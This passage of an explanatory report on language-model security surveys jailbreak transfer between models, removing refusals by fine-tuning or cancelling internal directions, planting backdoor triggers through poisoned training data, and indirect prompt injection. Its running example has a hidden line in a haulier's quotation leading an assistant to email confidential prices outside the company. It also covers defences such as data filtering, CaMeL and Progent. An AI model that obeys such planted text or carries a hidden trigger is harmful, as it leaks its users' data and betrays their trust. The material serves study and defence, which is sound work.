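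Audio should create the same problem. A model that processes speech directly may respond to tone, accent or background noise that a transcript leaves out, so a filter that reads only the transcript would miss part of the model's input. This is an inference from what happens with text and images, and it doesn't show how often audio attacks succeed.

### Why one jailbreak works on several models

If jailbreaks were accidents of one company's training, a prompt that works on one model would have no particular reason to work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 attack prompts, and collected ten answers to each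 prompt from each model. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for fully helpful and harmful. From the ten scores they calculated two quantities:

strength = average of the ten scores
success = highest of the ten scores

Strength measures how reliably a prompt works on the model where the attacker develops it, while success on a second model means that at least one of ten attempts gets through. The difference matters because answers to the same prompt vary. For roughly a quarter of the prompts, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.75, so a tester who collects a single answer can badly underestimate the risk.

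The researchers also needed a measure of how alike two models are. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one, a list of numbers taken about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations. Two models are similar if they place the same prompts near each other:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either

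Because the prompts were harmless, the measure doesn't simply detect that two models refuse the same things.

Across 380 pairings of models (each pair counted in both directions), a jailbreak prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more alike. Transfer here means how well strength on the first model predicts success on the second, not the share of all attacks that succeed, so a well-defended model could still show strong transfer. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

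The correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety data, so the researchers made some models more alike. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using the teacher's answers to harmless instructions and the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, even though the student was never trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

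Angell and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training are not the only cause, and that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that representing ordinary text in similar ways is enough to make models' weaknesses more alike, but not that the representation itself is defective. Two models with similar representations might also fail to extend their safety training in the same places, which would fit *Jailbroken* quite well. The experiment used only three pairs, each trained with one set of choices, so it can't show which explanation is right.

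The results also apply only to text-only models without outside filters. Transfer is often unreliable in other settings, and Angell and colleagues cite earlier work that failed to find image jailbreaks that transfer between models.

### Isolated tricks or shared weaknesses?

A sceptic would be partly right to say that this section gives too much importance to a collection of tricks, each of which the developer will soon patch. Targeted training stopped the best role-play prompt of 2023 on Claude v1.3, and newer models do better than older ones under the same attack. X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 80.5% of behaviours with Llama-3.3-70B but on 13.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The success rates in *Jailbroken*, such as 94% for one prompt on GPT-4, describe models of that time and shouldn't be used to judge current ones.

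Combining techniques can make attacks much more effective. One prompt that mixed several techniques worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude v1.3, although none of the techniques tested separately on Claude worked on more than 38%. Training against role-play attacks did not help much either, because at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not used to design the attacks, the mixed prompt still worked on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a newer open-weight model, but it covers only that model and seven categories of harm.

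Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible sets of three, so a developer can't train against each combination separately. Combinations are also common, as the labels in *PIAtlas* showed. Jailbreaks transfer more readily between similar models, which is further evidence that the weaknesses aren't accidents of one product. A patch can block one prompt and make the next harder to find while leaving the underlying weakness in place.

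Patches are still useful. Chen and colleagues relay an argument that jailbreaks are inevitable because no training data are complete and no model retrieves or interprets information perfectly. This may show that a model will sometimes make mistakes, but it is little help in estimating how often an attacker can produce a particular one. The difference between 80.5% and 13.8% matters to anyone choosing a model.

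Angell and colleagues recommend putting more effort into classifiers outside the model, which a developer can update without retraining the model. One model then doesn't have to both help users and screen for misuse. But a classifier is usually a language model too, and if it represents text much as the protected model does, the same prompt might work against both. The transfer study did not test this, so a developer who adds a classifier needs to test attacks against the two together.

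## What can an attacker do with access to the model itself?

A classifier outside the model protects only the systems that run it, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave out the developer's classifiers. They can also alter the model itself. Other attackers have much less access. For example, a customer might be able to submit training examples to a hosted service but not see the weights.

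### Four degrees of access

| What the attacker controls | What they can change | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The model and all the software around it | Only what training left in the weights: a tendency to refuse and any gaps in knowledge |
| A job on a hosted fine-tuning service | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | Account checks, screening of the examples, tests of the new version, classifiers, monitoring |
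| Part of the training data | What the model learns | The developer's data checks and later training, and everything around the deployed model |
| The settings for generating output | How the software picks the next piece of text | On a hosted service, everything outside the model |

An attacker who runs downloaded weights avoids the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring, because these run on the developer's servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can no longer see abuse or trace it to anyone. An insider who stole a closed model's weights would avoid these controls too.

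A skilled team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result, so that people who could never have done the work themselves can misuse it. This is harder with the largest open models, because even running them takes substantial computing power.

The freight company might use a hosted fine-tuning service to teach its assistant the house style from several thousand old emails. The developer can check who the company is, screen the emails, test the new version and keep running its classifiers on everything the assistant writes. The learned refusals are most at risk from fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues note can override them even on hosted models.

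A more limited attack is to change the generation settings, which determine how the software picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns. This can sometimes get past a refusal without any change to the question, as Chu, Liu and colleagues relay in *JailbreakRadar* (2025). A hosted service can limit the settings it offers and still check the answer. Someone with the weights has no such limits and can also interfere with the model's internal signals as it writes.

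### Why refusal is easy to remove

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, and safety training mostly teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" on top of abilities that are still there. An attacker therefore has to teach the model very little to make it comply.

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, February 2026), a Microsoft study, shows that training a model on a single prompt can make it comply with many kinds of harmful request that the training never mentioned. The study used 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The researchers trained each model on one fairly mild request for disinformation, without supplying an example answer.

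The most detailed results are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its rate of harmful compliance rose from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of harm, and from about zero to between 91% and 96% on three other benchmarks. On StrongREJECT, which discounts answers that comply without being useful, it reached only 46%. A model can stop refusing and still give unhelpful answers, but the gap between 93% and 46% has no single explanation because the benchmarks also use different requests and judges.

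A model can also "comply" because the training has damaged it. To allow for this, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied two quantities:

overall score = attack success rate × (ability after training ÷ ability before training)

Across the 15 models, training on one prompt averaged 79%, compared with 69% and 58% for two earlier ways of removing refusals. The 58% average leaves out several models that method didn't support. According to the paper, the loss of ability was usually within a few percent. But after single-prompt training, GPT-OSS-20B's score for following instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while its score on a test of general knowledge rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

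Refusal may be so fragile partly because it depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. Researchers can compare a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests to look for the directions in which they differ. In Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model, cancelling four such directions cut refusals from 100% to 28.6% on 42 harmful prompts, without changing the weights. This result covers only one model and a small set of prompts, but it is consistent with refusal being a thin layer over intact abilities.

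The single-prompt training seems to have changed more than the model's tendency to refuse. Gemma 3 12B rated the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and its average rating fell from 7.97 before the training to 5.96 after it. The training may have lowered the model's internal assessment of harm, or only the ratings it outputs.

Training data can also weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. Further training adjusts the weights that produce refusals, and if the new examples contain no refusals, nothing in the training preserves the behaviour. The freight company's emails contain thousands of helpful replies and probably no refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that harmless, widely used datasets have eroded safety training in this way. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous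 topics, quickly became ineffective after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Microsoft (2026) cautions that the study doesn't show today's safety training to be ineffective, since it reduces harmful output in many real deployments. That is fair for a hosted model whose weights outsiders can't access, but it is less reassuring for a downloaded model, because the people who will try to remove the refusals are those with the most reason to do so.

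The same study also trained an image generator on sexual prompts. This raised the share of harmful images in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a text model has already learned the forbidden material, so removing its refusals exposes it, whereas the image model may never have learned some of the concepts. If so, leaving material out of a model's training should protect better than training the model to refuse requests for it.

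### Planting a trigger in the training data

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where attackers can also publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material there, or in another source of training data, to change what a model learns. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the phrase.

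Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document linked a trigger to meaningless text.

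The trigger worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, even though the largest models also saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A bigger training set therefore does little to weaken the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

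A trigger that produces gibberish falls far short of a jailbreak because it only makes the model briefly useless, without giving the attacker anything a safeguard was protecting. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow or refuse instructions. A jailbreak trigger planted at that stage would have to survive later instruction and safety training, which the study did not test. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive safety training are inconclusive.

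The same paper also tests poisoned fine-tuning data, which comes closer to a jailbreak. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

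For an outsider, the difficulty is getting those examples into a developer's fine-tuning set. Companies often buy such data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have for tampering with web pages. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack from a poisoned web page to a jailbroken product. The attacker would also have to get the answer past any output classifier.

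### Screening jobs and retesting models

The most direct defence for a hosted fine-tuning service is to check the customer's examples before training on them. A classifier can reject a file full of weapons questions, but it is much less likely to catch examples that look harmless. The Microsoft result suggests that a single mild prompt could be enough to make a model unsafe, so a harmless-looking file is weak evidence that the resulting model will be safe. However, those researchers held the weights and controlled the whole training process, so their result doesn't show that any particular service would accept such a job.

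A developer can learn more by testing the finished model. Microsoft advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside their usual tests of ability when they adapt a model. After the email training, the freight company would check whether the assistant still refuses what it refused before, as well as whether its letters have improved. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release.

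Retesting works well for finding accidental damage but less well for finding a backdoor, because a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase will pass a test that doesn't include the phrase. A developer that hosts the model should therefore keep its output classifiers running even if the new version scores well.

The useful tests have to come before release, because nobody can make an attacker retest a downloaded model. The developer can fine-tune its own model the way an attacker might and measure what the altered version can do. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, proposes testing models before open release to see how well they resist the removal of refusals. It also proposes obligations for inference providers, the companies that run models for other people. These providers can put classifiers and account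 checks back around an open model, which would protect their own services but would not affect an attacker with a private copy.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to train models so that removing the safeguards takes far more work than a few steps of fine-tuning, which is called tamper-resistant training. A related approach, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

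Attempts to make models resist tampering have had poor results so far. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. They left one well-known method out of their experiments because it was costly and delicate to run, and because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem, and concludes from earlier evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

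### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests the alternative of never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used unfiltered data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

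The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two of them from the training data. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the looser version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

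The researchers used harmless questions as a proxy to test the models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that never presented the options side by side.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training by circuit breaking or similar methods. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects showed no decline. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

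Ten thousand training steps is not an enormous obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material. The data and tests behind the benchmark they used cost its creators over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. It is unknown whether this would hold back a well-funded attacker.

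Filtered models can also use information in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included the relevant passage there. Adding circuit breaking reduced their ability to do this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. A person who can already find the right document may gain little from having the model read it. The weakness matters more if the model can combine many documents or correct the reader's mistakes.

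Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data. It seems to do little about tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on rare facts. The study covers only one subject and uses fairly weak models that weren't trained as chat assistants.

Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less useful text when a harmless article contains one dangerous passage. They used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

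slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering, and both figures grew with model size. The 7,000 figure compares two ways of training from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much computing an attacker would need to undo the filter. The paper reports that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model has to understand a subject before it can decline to discuss it.

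*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression, which pushes the model away from medical knowledge while it trains on filtered data. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the 1-billion-parameter version needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model protected by filtering alone. These results are promising, but they come from small models and a harmless subject. Biological models, which work with proteins or genomes instead of ordinary language, are a more direct case. Filtering is the usual safeguard for these models, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the resistance of filtering to tampering was still untested.

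### The case for open weights

Most of the findings above depend on open models, which is one reason for developers to keep releasing weights. Microsoft's researchers could look inside Gemma because Google had published it, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study how filtering works. Outsiders with access only to a chat window could not have run these experiments.

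Open models also help defenders directly. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can adapt them and run them on their own machines to look for software flaws or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few suppliers. A hospital can keep patient records on its premises, and speakers of a neglected language can train a model that a large company would not bother to make. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which releases open-weight models. Z.AI therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, but the benefits are real.

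Developers can also release a model in stages instead of keeping it closed or publishing its weights immediately. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to stop the release, but it can't preserve the safeguards outside the model once the weights are public.

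How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. If an equally capable open model is available, withholding another prevents little harm. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for a single release but warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable compared with the one before.

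## How do tools, documents and other parts of the system let attacks in?

Someone who has neither the model's weights nor an account can still attack a hosted assistant by writing something it will read. The haulier in the freight example is in this position and controls only one document. That can be enough, because the document reaches the model the same way as the model's instructions, and the surrounding software acts on what the model writes.

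### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Database programmers met a similar problem decades ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms meant for names. They largely solved it by sending their own commands to the database separately from what users typed, so that the database never runs a name as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives all its input as one sequence of text.

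Damianakis and Psounis write the model's context as

C = (s, u, d)

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything else, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs, stored memories and messages from other agents. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. A direct injection puts the attacker's text in u, and an indirect injection puts it in d. The formula keeps the three apart more neatly than the model does. Developers mark the boundaries with special pieces of text and train the model to respect them, but this produces only a tendency, much as safety training produces a tendency to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

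Clearer markers between information and instructions would help, but the same sentence can be either. Suppose a clerk gives the assistant a haulier's quotation that asks the reader to confirm by email. The request is information if the clerk wants a summary, and an instruction if the clerk has told the assistant to do whatever the haulier needs. The right reading depends on what the clerk wanted, and clerks are often vague about that. A model that ignored every request in every document would be safer, but it couldn't follow a returns procedure or fill in a form according to its notes.

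AI vendors try to resolve conflicts between instructions by ranking their sources. In the summary by Damianakis and Psounis, the developer's fixed rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the operator's prompt and the user's message. Retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. But the model itself has to apply the ranking, so it must work out where each sentence came from, and an attacker can format a sentence to look as if it came from a higher-ranked source.

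### A quotation that sends an email

Greshake and colleagues, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), introduced indirect prompt injection as a new kind of attack. They demonstrated it on test applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that once a model is connected to outside text and other software, its inputs and outputs are no longer controlled, so a stranger can affect its users remotely.

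In the freight example, the hidden line in the quotation presents sending last year's prices to the haulier as a routine step. The clerk's task already involves prices, a quotation and an email, so another email does not look out of place, and the model writes a tool call containing the haulier's address.

The email software sends the message because the assistant has permission to use the clerk's account, and the software cannot check whose idea the message was. Security engineers call a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". The haulier cannot open last year's file or use the company's email, but the assistant can do both because it is working with the clerk's rights. The assistant then finishes the comparison correctly, so the clerk has no reason to suspect anything unless the answer mentions the extra email.

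Attacks of this kind have already worked against commercial products. Damianakis and Psounis list several that vendors have confirmed, including EchoLeak, which could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. Another flaw let attackers run code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Hidden instructions are still rare on the web as a whole. One scan found just over 12,000 among 1.2 billion web addresses, about one in 100,000, and not all of those were malicious. But Google measured a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. An attacker with a particular target will also put the text where that target's assistant is likely to retrieve it.

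### Tools, memories and other agents

A model chooses a tool by reading a short description of what the tool does. Whoever writes that description is writing into the model's context window, often before the assistant has used any tool. A hostile description for a currency converter could also affect how the model uses an email tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, tool descriptions are untrusted by default. The freight company should read the description of any outside supplier's tool before installing it and again after every update.

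Long-term memory lets an injection outlast the conversation it arrived in. If the assistant stores a false note that the haulier's prices need no comparison, the note can affect decisions months later, even after the original quotation is deleted. Mia and colleagues describe two defences. A-MemGuard compares the conclusions an agent would draw from several related memories and flags any that differ from the rest, which works only if the other memories are sound. SMSR attaches to each memory a cryptographic record of who wrote it, and randomly leaves some memories out to see whether the result changes. It needs secret keys that attackers can't reach, and its tests mostly used invented company scenarios.

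Agents can also pass injections to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database containing a hidden instruction and reports to a coordinating agent, so the injected text reaches both. A message from another agent may look more trustworthy than a web page, even if both contain the same text. Researchers have built injections that copy themselves from agent to agent, in one case testing them with up to 100 agents. Mia and colleagues find that current defences for communication between agents mostly monitor it or raise alerts, and generally don't enforce checks on who an agent is or where its message came from.

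Attackers can also use the programming interface. An attacker who can edit the conversation history may add a fake earlier answer in which the model agreed to help. Vendors disagree about how much authority a model's earlier answers should have. Some interfaces also let the caller write the start of the next answer or require a rigid format, which can leave little room for a refusal. The freight company can reduce these risks by keeping the history on its own server, where a clerk's browser can't alter it.

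A filter can miss an attack when it checks different text from what the model reads. For example, it may check only the first few pages of a forty-page document when the model receives all of it. Damianakis and Psounis note that attackers can also hide text from people, or from the software that extracts text, without changing what the model receives. Developers can prevent this mismatch by running the filter on exactly the text that will enter the context window.

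### A safe answer can hide an unsafe step

Most jailbreak tests judge only the final answer, so they miss unsafe plans, memories and tool calls. To measure these, Mia and colleagues built an agent from two small open-weight models, with Qwen3.5-4B choosing the tools and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing the final answer. The researchers gave the agent harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and tried three attacks. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, TRACE breaks a harmful goal into parts and revises its approach, and MINJA plants material in the agent's memory. They also tested a defence in which the model evaluates its own answer. The final answers and the steps behind them differed most in safety under TRACE and MINJA.

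| Condition | Unsafe final answers | Unsafe steps inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.46% | Plans: 26.00% |
| TRACE | 11.54% | Plans: 91.49% |
| TRACE with self-evaluation | 0% | Plans: 93.62% |
| MINJA | 17.31% | Memory: 93.18% |
| MINJA with self-evaluation | 0% | Memory: 95.65% |

TRACE had a large effect on the agent's plans, but checking only the final answers would miss it, because slightly fewer of them were unsafe with the attack than without it. (The percentages fit a test of 52 tasks, in which case the drop is a single answer.) With TRACE and MINJA, self-evaluation removed every unsafe answer but did not change the plans or memories, and the agent retrieved the planted memories in every condition with MINJA. Self-evaluation also increased the average run time with TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds.

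These results come from small models and an automatic judge. The tasks themselves were harmful, so some unsafe steps were likely even without an attack, and the judge rated 75% of the agent's task-related tool interactions as unsafe in that case. An unsafe plan also does no damage unless something carries it out. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust tests that record only answers.

### How often hidden instructions succeed

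Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7% in a competition that Gray Swan organised in March and April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The gap is consistent with developers having put more work into resisting hostile users than malicious documents, but the 22 models tested are now old, and the scenarios for the two kinds of attack may have differed in difficulty.

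A later competition dealt only with indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, report 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Across 41 scenarios, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across model families.

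To count as a success, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Gray Swan argues that concealment allows real damage at scale, because users can't protect themselves from something they can't see. This requirement makes the 3.2% figure harder to compare with other results, since an attack that worked but showed up in the agent's reply would count as a failure.

Developers have made progress since then. In Anthropic's own results of July 2026, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within fifteen attempts, the success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance, at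 least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured figure is lower, which may mean that the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios.

Anthropic has an interest in a table that its own models lead, so outside measurements are valuable. One is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, where the rates within fifteen attacks run from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. iAfrica reports 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's last place doesn't suggest favouritism.

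The difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to ignore when choosing a model, but small differences among the best scores mean much less. The iAfrica account mentions 25 scenarios for reward hacking but doesn't say how many tested prompt injection, so it is hard to tell whether 2.3% and 2.5% differ at all. VentureBeat adds that a score against known attacks isn't comparable with a success rate against an attacker who adapts in real time.

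Even the lowest attack success rates are a problem for anyone whose assistant reads a lot of outside text. An attacker who sent one document to a thousand companies, with a 0.2% chance of success at each, would expect about two successes. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

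### Training the model to resist

One response is to train the model to be better at ignoring orders in documents. Developers can show it documents that contain injected instructions and reward answers that carry on with the user's task. OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to give some sources priority over others. SecAlign uses preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers. Meta has developed an open-weight version of SecAlign.

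Training protects the model wherever it reads text, without requiring the freight company to rebuild its software. It also covers attacks that don't involve tools. For example, an attacker might hide a line instructing the model to describe the haulier as the most reliable on the market. Permission checks won't catch this, because the assistant is only writing a comparison, but a model that ignores the line will get the comparison right.

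But this kind of defence only makes each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying. Damianakis and Psounis mention automated attackers, trained by trial and error, that have defeated it. They report broad agreement among practitioners that no behaviour of the model makes an agent safe if the agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out.

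### Limiting what a deceived model can do

System designers start by assuming that an injection will sometimes fool the model. The freight assistant has every capability on the practitioners' list, since it opens last year's prices, reads documents from hauliers and sends email. Removing any one of these would stop the theft. The company could let the assistant email only its own staff, which would cause little disruption because the accounts department is inside the company. Barring it from outside documents would prevent it from comparing quotations.

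A more flexible method is to set permissions for each task. Progent does this with rules that state which tools an agent may call and with what details, such as the address on an email. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules, so a persuasive document can't influence the check. The system can tighten the rules automatically but needs approval to loosen them. Mia and colleagues point out that Progent doesn't stop attacks that only distort the agent's text, and that an ambiguous task can weaken its guarantees.

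CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning a task from reading untrusted documents. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted documents but can't give instructions to the planning model.

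For the clerk's request, the program might find the two quotations, extract a price from each, compare them and email the result to accounts. The hidden line can't add another email because the planning model never reads the quotation. The line could still make the quarantined model report a false price. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels before each tool call. If the plan had taken a recipient's address from the quotation, the check could block the email because the label on last year's prices doesn't list the haulier as a reader.

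The protection depends on the clerk's request being genuine and on somebody having written the right policies. Mia and colleagues also warn that steps that are each permitted can together cause a leak. For example, one rule might allow the assistant to save prices in a shared folder, while another allows hauliers to open that folder.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar defence, DRIFT, with five models. Across both defences, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, they succeeded 50.4% of the time in one condition and 34.7% in another. The effect on usefulness is less clear. Without attacks, the defended agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of their tasks,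 depending on the model and the defence, while undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2%. Some combinations therefore seem practical, while others would leave most of the work to people. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less encouraging results for a CaMeL-style defence and an adaptation of Progent, which it tested on agents that run commands on a computer. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and the adapted Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which usefulness was measured. Of the added defences, only Meta's version of SecAlign, which relies on training the model, measurably improved security.

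This is weak evidence against CaMeL itself. The version in *INFUSE* kept the idea of a policy based only on the user's request, but left out the program interpreter and the quarantined model, which keep hostile text away from the planner. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to its own adaptations for the same reason. The result matters more to a company that plans to add a simplified version to an existing agent, because its agent may have the drawbacks of the defense and little of the protection.

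The system can also require a person to approve sensitive actions, although people often approve without reading. It helps to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email to an outside address. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and attachments directly from the tool call, because a summary written by a manipulated model may leave them out.

AttriGuard, another defence that Mia and colleagues describe, reruns the agent's decision under changed conditions to see whether the user's request supports the tool call or the untrusted text caused it. This would probably catch the email to the haulier, since nothing in the clerk's request called for it. It works less well when users delegate decisions to outside content. If the clerk tells the assistant to do whatever the quotation requires, the legitimate actions will depend on the haulier's text as much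 as the theft does.

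## How do persuasion, false identity and insiders defeat safeguards?

Permission checks protect an assistant only if the person giving instructions is correctly identified and has honest reasons for asking. An attacker with a convincing story, a false name or someone else's account may not need to break any of the checks. The attacker can aim the story at the model, which people address much as they would a person, or at the staff and customers who use it.

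### Classic persuasion tried on a model

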